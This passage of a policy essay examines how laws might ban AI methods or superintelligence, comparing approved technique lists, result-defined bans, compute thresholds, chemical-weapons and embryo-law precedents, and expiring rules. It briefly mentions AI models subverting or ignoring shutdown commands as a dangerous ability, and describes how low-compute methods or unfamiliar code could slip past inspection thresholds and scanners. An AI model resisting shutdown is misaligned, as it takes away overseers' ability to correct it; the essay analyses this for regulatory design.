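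Scher and colleagues add that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds are critical to leading models. If those people stopped, progress could slow a great deal. But Scher and colleagues admit that a small team working on an alternative paradigm with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

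Both arguments can be right about different laws. Under MIRI's plan, a government would limit compute, track chips and restrict research, so displaced researchers would have little to work with. The sample clause would ban only the method. A company would keep its staff, its data centres and much of its revenue, since it could go on selling the models it had already trained. It could legally and immediately move all of these to the most promising uncovered method. In the model, that might raise the yearly improvement from threefold to fivefold and cut the time needed to close a 100-fold gap from 4.2 years to 2.9. If a ban instead shrank the field until uncovered methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, closing the same gap would take 11.4 years, a larger difference than a better definition of "transformer" could make.

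Barnett's results give some reason to doubt that hardware limits would stop discovery, as the most optimistic version assumes. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would need support from other measures, such as laws. But his data come from years when researchers had plenty of compute and colleagues, and a field under legal pressure might produce fewer ideas as well as run smaller experiments.

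### Whether the next leading method will be new

Some prominent researchers expect present methods to fall short of human-level intelligence. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The question did not define "current approaches", and language models have improved a lot since, so the answers might be different today.

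Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known sceptic. He thinks systems that predict words cannot learn enough about the physical world. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", which predict how a situation will change using a simplified internal description instead of words or pixels. He has also long advised researchers to rely less on reinforcement learning and more on planning.

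V-JEPA 2, a system from his former team that Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data, by predicting the results of possible movements and choosing the one predicted to come closest to a target picture. The network is a Vision Transformer and the planner is clearly an agent, so the sample clause does not cover the system only because nobody trained it by RL. It would still count as a planner under the definition in *Science*, though its plans cover only a few seconds.

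Sutton, a pioneer of RL, is also sceptical of language models, though his essay *The Bitter Lesson* is popular among people who build them. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience, without first imitating people. A ban on RL would cover such agents, but a ban on language models would not. Legislatures that followed these two critics of language models would therefore write opposite definitions. Byrnes, who also doubts that language models will be enough, agrees with Sutton that RL is important.

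Many people who run AI companies expect present methods to be enough. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence as people had traditionally understood the term, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Past progress gives his view some support, because Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in text prediction to larger models and more data, and the rest to better algorithms. But their estimate covers only the period after deep learning took over, and it cannot show whether the same approach will keep working up to any particular level of ability.

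The disagreement matters more for a method-defined ban than for other kinds. If Altman is right, the sample clause would block the fastest route to the systems its supporters fear, delaying them until another method caught up, perhaps several years later. If LeCun is right, it would forbid a technology that was never going to become superintelligent and leave the dangerous research legal.

On a view between these two, present methods can automate AI research but go no further, and the automated researchers then discover whatever comes next. Scher and colleagues fear something like this and want to halt progress before AI can do such work. If this view is right, the transformer could be a passing stage and still be the right thing to restrict, but only if the restriction came before the automated researchers had found a replacement.

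## Approved lists of techniques, and bans on results instead of methods

A list of forbidden methods doesn't cover methods invented later. Drafters can try to avoid this by listing the permitted methods and forbidding the rest, by forbidding a result however it is produced, or by attaching the list of forbidden methods to a broader prohibition. The sample clause reads quite differently under each approach.

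### Permitting only listed methods

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains an approved-technique list. A version of the sample clause on the same plan would be:

> No person may use more than 10²² operations to train an AI system except by methods on the approved list, or more than 10²⁴ operations by any method.

An international technical body would keep the list. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the body would have to receive all the training code, full access to the data, and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site, check that the code used only listed techniques, and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse approval. The technical body could also halt a run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

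An approved list changes who has to act when a new method appears. Under the original clause, a regulator has to notice Mamba, decide that it is dangerous and get the law changed. Under an approved list, large Mamba runs are illegal until somebody lists Mamba, so its developers have a reason to explain it to the regulator. If American officials in 2020 had listed the networks that exporters could use freely, instead of naming the one that needed a licence, the Vision Transformer would have needed a licence from the day it appeared.

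The draft also avoids the argument about what counts as reinforcement learning, because it defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This covers policy gradients, evolution strategies, preference optimisation and distillation. It does not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine or AlphaEvolve, which leave the model's weights unchanged, so neither would have to use a listed technique.

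Naming methods precisely is also difficult in an approved list. A vague entry there lets dangerous work through, whereas a vague entry in a ban catches harmless work. An entry for "attention" would permit the linear transformer and anything else later built on the general attention formula, while an entry for "softmax attention" would require a developer who changed one function to apply for approval. Listed techniques could also be dangerous in combination, which is why the State Department's 1992 allowance for 40-bit encryption forbade applying two permitted ciphers to the same data.

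An approved list also needs a test for deciding which techniques go on it. Drug regulators forbid the sale of medicines they haven't approved, but they can base each decision on a clinical trial. The article that creates the AI list contains no equivalent test. An obvious test, whether a technique makes models more capable for the same compute, would exclude almost every improvement worth having, because stopping such improvements is one of the agreement's aims.

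### The cost to harmless work

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model to read scans, using 3 × 10²² operations and a new way of adjusting the weights. The technical body would have to list the new technique first, and either the United States or China could veto the listing. The veto rule doesn't require a safety reason, so a government could block a technique because a rival's company had invented it. The hospitals would probably use an older method and get a slightly worse model.

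Narrow systems can also be large. In 2024, the biotechnology company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. That is over the absolute limit, although the model can't hold a conversation or operate a computer. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorise work on safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, above 10²⁴ if necessary. How much the limit hindered such work would therefore depend on how quickly and generously an agency under two rival governments granted exceptions.

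The draft would restrict general-purpose models more. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit of 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. People could keep using them but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The draft would not affect most small projects, including the warehouse robot. Its definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers, as its drafters admit, but they don't need 10²² operations to train.

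### Cheap methods below the threshold

Below 10²² FLOP, the draft lets anyone train by any method "without oversight or approval". The 16 H100 chips that people could keep outside monitored buildings cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At a realistic speed, the 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

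The list therefore controls new methods less tightly the more efficient they are. If an unlisted method cut compute by 10%, most large runs using it would still be above the inspection threshold, and inspectors would reject it. If it cut compute by 90%, a run of 5 × 10²² operations would need only 5 × 10²¹, which is below the threshold, so nobody would inspect it. The absolute limit is 100 times the threshold, so a method 100 times as efficient as the listed ones could match the strongest ordinary model the agreement allows without being inspected. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, methods would reach that efficiency in 4.2 years.

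The list would still slow a discovery down. A laboratory can invent a method on eight chips, but it often needs much larger runs to find out whether the method's advantage grows with scale. Those runs would be illegal until the technical body listed the method. The small experiments behind the original transformer would have been legal. They showed that the transformer translated well, but not that it would become the basis of nearly all leading language models.

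If a powerful method that needs little compute appeared, the head of the technical body could respond the same day. Urgent changes to the compute thresholds, the size limit for unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research take effect immediately but lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a change. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that makes 10²¹ operations as useful as 10²³ used to be, and the head lowers the threshold to 10²⁰ that afternoon. If either government objects, the old threshold returns within a month, and anyone with 16 H100s can then complete a run of 10²² operations in a week.

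The head of the body cannot change the approved list in an emergency. That makes sense for additions, since waiting only delays a technique's use. Removing a technique that turned out to be dangerous could be urgent, but inspectors could still refuse particular runs, and the technical body could pause a whole "class of training runs" if its monitoring gave cause for alarm.

For slower changes, according to MIRI, the technical body could update most definitions subject to a veto, while fundamental changes would need consensus on the council. The parties would also review the agreement every three years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²² operations at the first review would do what had taken 2.7 × 10²³ at the start.

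### The research article

Apart from its general ban on superintelligence, the draft restricts new methods that need little compute only through its separate article on research. That article's restrictions extend to improvements that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce" the compute they need, but it sets no numerical threshold for either.

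A graduate student who finds a way to halve the compute for a small language task could reasonably think that halving is not dramatic. Five such discoveries by different students would together cut the compute 32-fold, perhaps without any of the students breaking the rule. If the agency counted every halving as dramatic, it would restrict a large part of ordinary machine-learning research, including work on making small models cheaper to run.

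Scher and colleagues propose a research division that would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies and classify restricted work as either banned or merely monitored. National agencies would set up secure ways to report accidental discoveries. An engineer who has to guess how a jury will interpret the word "equivalent" has no such help. But the student would have to suspect that her result matters before she asks, and asking would disclose it to an agency that answers to two governments.

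The article also covers other paradigms, and Scher and colleagues warn in a note that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop new paradigms just outside its wording. Even with this article in place, they acknowledge in the abstract of the published version of July 2026 that advances in development methods could weaken the agreement. They claim only that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today".

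### Forbidding the result

A result-defined version of the sample clause needs no list:

> No person may develop, by any method, an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

This follows the Sanders–Casar bill. In a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the bill's sponsors define superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". This definition would apply to a transformer, a Mamba model, Byrnes's brain-like system or a method from 2035 without amendment.

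The sponsors had described the banned systems differently when they announced the bill three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's summary from that time also differs from the press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

| Document | Comparison with people | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
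| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow governments, or can do such things as subvert shutdown commands |
| Press release on introduction, 23 September | Exceeds people across most domains | Could destroy or disempower humanity |

These differences can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose officials recognise ten domains, and a model matches people in seven, exceeds them in two and falls short in one. Under the September summary it would be superintelligent, because it matches or exceeds people in nine domains. Under the later wording it would be legal, because it exceeds them in only two.

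The documents also differ on the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The press release of 3 September treats it as a reason to ban a system. The summary lists it, along with carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, among the dangerous abilities that a new agency would help to remove. The two documents therefore leave unclear whether a company whose model had once ignored a shutdown command would face a repair order or what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

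The bill would also prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Counting the halt on self-improvement that Casar describes, the bill would ban a process and a use as well as a result.

A statute of this kind also has to define its own terms, because politicians don't use them the way researchers do. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that he had ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, a usage that would cover even spam filters.

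### Testing current models against the bill

It's unclear whether today's leading models are legal under the final wording, because "human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, a professional in the field or the best person in the world. Leading models answer medical questions and write code better than the average adult, so a court using that standard might well find that they exceed human performance across most domains. If the court compared the models with the best human experts, they would probably be legal.

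Whether a model beats people in "most domains" depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose it beats them at medicine, law, mathematics and programming but not at teaching, negotiation or scientific judgement. That is four domains out of seven, a majority. If an official counts mathematics and programming as one domain, it is three out of six, only half. Neither division is obviously wrong, and a developer could hire experts to defend whichever one suited it.

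OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced their bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that roughly matches human abilities across the board. If Brockman is right, Astra was superintelligent under the summary published that day, because matching people was enough, but it may not be under the wording of 23 September. Brockman has a commercial reason to praise the model, but under either version a claim like his could become evidence in a prosecution.

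The part of the definition about disempowering humanity is just as hard to apply. In the September announcement, Casar said that AI models were already too powerful to control properly and that Congress should immediately ban "AI systems too powerful to control". Those remarks support Reason's objection that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors could reply that overthrowing a government takes far more ability than breaking into one company, and that the bill bans only the ability to overthrow a government, which seems a fair reading of the final wording. But nobody knows how to measure how much more ability it takes, and a regulator could hardly test directly whether a model could overthrow a government.

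### Why a developer may not know in advance

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system, but they limit it by compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities. A developer under a ban defined by results would therefore start each large training run without knowing whether it was legal.

She could test saved copies of the model during the run and stop if one came too close to the line. This would catch gradual progress, but a new ability might appear between two tests or only after post-training. A model could also be legal on the day of its release and illegal six months later because a stranger had written better tools for it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent code, for example, roughly tripled one model's score on programming tasks without changing the model. The September summary's wording about easy modification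 covered this case, but the sponsors later left that wording out of their description.

Criminal law usually handles uncertain outcomes through recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Suppose that each large training run has a 2% chance of producing a forbidden system, and that companies do 50 such runs a year. Each developer can truthfully say that her run will almost certainly be legal, but the chance that at least one run produces a forbidden system is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If juries regard a 2% risk as acceptable, the ban will probably fail within the year. If they don't, the ban forbids all 50 runs, although 49 of them would probably have done no harm. These figures are invented, and real runs are not independent, but any small risk that many developers take has the same effect.

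A ban on a result needs something officials can check before the result occurs, and so far every proposal has used a proxy. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill bases its temporary pause on a compute threshold. The Los Angeles Times reported that developers would need federal approval before deployment once the new department had written safety rules. The first article of Scher and colleagues' draft forbids superintelligence "by any means", but a later article presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it. Prosecutors would then have to prove only the number of operations.

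### A list backed by a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, combines a broad prohibition with a list. It defines toxic chemicals as those that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through their action on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes.

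Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's lists, and waterworks and factories use it by the tonne. In 2023, investigators for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Under the convention, the chlorine in those cylinders was a chemical weapon because of its intended use.

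The convention also has three schedules, or lists of chemicals, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, which contains nerve agents and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A chemical missing from the schedules is not subject to routine inspection, but it is still illegal as a weapon.

The difference mattered for the Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret from the 1970s. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov helped to make the programme public in 1992, but the convention's schedules did not list the agents. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A woman who came into contact with the poison later died. The attack was a use of chemical weapons under the convention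 even though the agent was on no schedule. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules, and the additions took effect in June 2020.

In August 2020, weeks after the updated list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The general prohibition again covered a substance the list had missed.

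A version of the sample clause on this model would be:

> No person may train an AI system except for a permitted purpose, by methods and on a scale consistent with that purpose. Anyone who trains a transformer by reinforcement learning to act as an agent, or lets an AI system improve itself, must declare it and admit inspectors. The agency may add methods to this list.

The warehouse robot would be legal, but its makers would have to declare it. An agent for attacking power grids would be illegal whether it was a transformer or a Mamba model, because no permitted purpose requires it. If the list became obsolete, the agency would lose information, but the attack agent would still be illegal.

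The rule about scale is the most useful part to borrow, because it lets officials treat quantity as evidence of purpose. A chemist who says she is researching antidotes is believable if she keeps a few grams of nerve agent, but not if she keeps several tonnes. Similarly, a company that says it is training a robot to stack boxes can't easily explain why it needs 10²⁵ operations.

### Where the chemical comparison fails

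The argument from scale works only for narrow purposes. AI companies mainly sell general assistants, which improve with size, so any amount of compute is consistent with that purpose. The agency must either permit general assistants, in which case the rule about scale excludes almost nothing at the frontier, or ban the industry's main product. The chemical treaty didn't face this choice because no commercial product improves by becoming more like a nerve agent.

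A test of purpose also fails if the danger is an accident. Whoever dropped chlorine on Douma presumably meant to hurt people, but people who fear superintelligence mostly think its makers will have good intentions and lose control anyway. A company that wants to cure cancer could pass a test of intention while building the system the ban is meant to prevent. Drafters would have to replace intention with foreseeable risk, and they would again face the problem of predicting what a model will be able to do.

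They could instead keep purpose as a way to sort applications. A developer with a narrow purpose and a modest amount of compute would at most have to declare her work. One with a general purpose would have to show more, whatever her motives. This is close to the presumption in the MIRI draft, where unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Embryos without fertilisation

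Courts can sometimes repair a definition that new technology has made outdated. The British Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, when fertilising an egg was the only known way to make a human embryo. The Act regulated research on embryos and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete".

Dolly the sheep, whose birth scientists announced in 1997, came from a different process called cell nuclear replacement. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg, inserts the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, and stimulates the result to develop without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the ProLife Alliance, a group that opposed embryo research, argued that cloned human embryos therefore fell outside the Act and were unregulated. He wanted to force Parliament to legislate again.

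The High Court agreed with him in November 2001. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency law that made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". In effect this was an approved list with one entry, fertilisation, so the ban covered every future method of cloning without naming any.

The government also appealed, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled unanimously that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos outside the body. The Act was directed to the embryos, "not to the manner of their creation", which Parliament had taken for granted because it knew of only one. The words about fertilisation specified when an embryo came under the Act, and leaving cloned embryos unregulated would have defeated its purpose.

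A prosecutor could make a similar argument about the sample clause, saying that the legislature wanted to stop dangerous agents and wrote "transformer" because the agents it knew were transformers. But a legislature in 2026 knows about Mamba, linear attention and other techniques, whereas Parliament in 1990 did not know about cloned embryos. A judge could conclude that the legislature left those techniques out on purpose. The prosecutor's argument would be much stronger for an architecture invented after the ban.

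The same judgment shows the limits of generous interpretation. The 1990 Act also prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. Quintavalle argued that, if the Act applied to cloning, this prohibition must forbid it. The Lords disagreed, because cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg, and no embryo exists until afterwards. They read the Act's definition of an embryo according to its purpose, but they would not extend the ban on a named technique to a similar one, and the sample clause consists entirely of named techniques.

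American courts have been stricter still in criminal cases. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of William McBoyle, who had arranged to have a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma in 1926. Federal law made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and its definition included any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, and stealing one does the same harm as stealing a car. But the Court reasoned that ordinary people would picture a vehicle that runs on land, and that they deserve fair warning of what the law forbids. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

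Quintavalle's case was easier in this respect, since he was asking the court to declare what the law meant and nobody was facing prison. Under a ban with sentences of up to 20 years, a judge would probably lean toward the narrow reading in *McBoyle*. Legislators who want the definition to cover new techniques should say so in the text. The British Parliament did this in 2008, when it extended the definition of an embryo to include an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo".

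### Judges and enforcement software

A government might enforce a ban on AI methods partly with software. A program could scan training code in data centres for the features of a transformer or an RL update, or a chip could block certain calculations. Such software applies the definition its programmers wrote, without a person to judge whether a variation matters. If the scanner looks for softmax attention and a developer uses another function, the scanner passes the run.

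Physical limits are just as literal. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 algorithms requires much faster data transfer between chips than running a finished model does. Slow cables would let people use old models but not train new ones. They wouldn't stop a new training method that needs little communication between chips. The draft therefore restricts research into such methods, so the physical limit depends on a rule that people have to interpret.

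A judge can consider facts the drafters never imagined and interpret their rule by its purpose. She can reject a company's claim that all its training runs are experimental, and she can exempt the warehouse robot when a rule covers it by accident. The reasons she gives also help other developers predict how she would treat their designs.

But courts are much slower. In the embryo case, sixteen months passed between the High Court's ruling and the Lords' judgment. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given language model would halve almost twice in that time. Courts also have to wait for somebody to bring a case. Quintavalle sued to expose the gap, but a developer who benefits from a gap will keep quiet.

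Scanners could sort runs by passing those whose code they recognised from an approved list and holding the rest for a person to review. Their mistakes would then delay harmless work instead of permitting dangerous work. If a data centre started 1,000 runs a day and the scanner failed to recognise 5% of them, officials would have to review 50 a day, and they would face the same pressure to click "approve" as engineers who review AI-written code.

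### Technology-neutral law

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether laws should mention particular technologies. A technology-neutral law describes conduct or effects without specifying the means. The European Union moved toward this approach when it replaced the list of techniques in its 2021 proposal for an AI Act with a general definition of an AI system.

In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops treats technology neutrality as a sensible starting point rather than an absolute principle, because a law has to last and also tell people what it requires. More abstract wording helps a law last but, beyond some point, makes its requirements unclear. A ban on "dangerous AI" would never go out of date, but no engineer could use it to decide whether to start a training run. Legislators can get some durability and some clarity by putting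 the general aim in the statute and the technical detail in regulations that an agency can change quickly.

Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, US federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that simply announced that "transformer" now included Mamba would probably lose in court. Congress would have to explicitly give the agency the power to add methods to the list, as the last sentence of the purpose-based clause does.

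The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that technological change causes several legal problems. A new technology may need its own rules, it may be unclear how old rules apply to it, old rules may cover too much or too little, and some rules may become obsolete. Technology-neutral wording helps mainly when old rules cover too little. It can make uncertainty worse, as the phrase "most domains" does, and it doesn't make clear when a rule has become obsolete. If language models turned out to be a dead end, a precise ban on them would be obviously obsolete, but a vague ban on "advanced AI" could go on restricting harmless research for years.

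In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the American law professor Paul Ohm defended naming specific technologies in laws on police surveillance. A neutral law extends to each new device without anyone debating whether it should. A law about telephones goes out of date when people stop using them, and the legislature then has to reconsider the question in light of new facts. Ohm sees this as an advantage and compares it to giving a law an expiry date.

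His argument depends on somebody powerful being unhappy when a law goes out of date. If a surveillance law stops covering the way criminals communicate, the police will ask for a new one. Developers whose AI method falls outside a ban have no reason to complain, so legislators can't count on being asked to update it.

### Rules that expire

An explicit expiry date brings a rule up for review whether or not anybody complains. It also makes a precise rule less risky to write, because drafters can name today's methods in terms engineers understand, knowing that those terms will be wrong in a few years and that their successors will have to replace them.

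Much depends on what lapses, because that decides what happens if nobody acts:

| What expires | If nobody renews it |
|---|---|
| A ban or licence requirement, such as the geospatial rule | The restricted activity becomes free |
| An emergency tightening, as in the MIRI draft | The old, looser limit returns |
| A technique's place on an approved list | Large training runs may no longer use it |
| An exemption for a company or project | The work must stop or fit the general rule |

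When the geospatial rule expired in 2023, exporters were freed from its restrictions, although nobody had decided that the software was now harmless. Legislators who think that one mistake could be irreversible would want most expiry dates to apply to permissions rather than restrictions. Companies would then ask for renewal themselves, since they would lose money if they forgot. The drawback is that a quarrel in the legislature, or a veto by one of two governments, could shut down ordinary businesses that had done nothing wrong.

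The interval also matters because, at Ho and colleagues' central rate, the compute needed for a given language model falls about sevenfold in two years and fiftyfold in four. A two-year term would keep the numbers roughly current but would not protect against a sudden jump like the transformer, which is why the MIRI draft also has emergency powers.

The United States has some experience with renewing temporary bans in drug law. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration banned all substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for two years. It defined them by their chemical structure because traffickers had been making small changes to the molecule faster than officials could ban each version. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The debates were largely about prison sentences and researchers' access to the substances. Meanwhile nitazenes,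 another family of opioids that chemists first made in the 1950s, were turning up in overdose deaths. Their structure is different, so the definition did not cover them, and officials banned them mostly one at a time.

Each deadline had made Congress decide whether to keep the definition without making it consider whether the definition still described the danger. A renewal clause for a ban on AI methods could also require the agency to report, before every vote, on the most capable systems the current wording leaves out, how much compute they need, and how fast that amount is falling. A legislature would need this information to estimate how long the wording will last, and at present nobody has to collect it.
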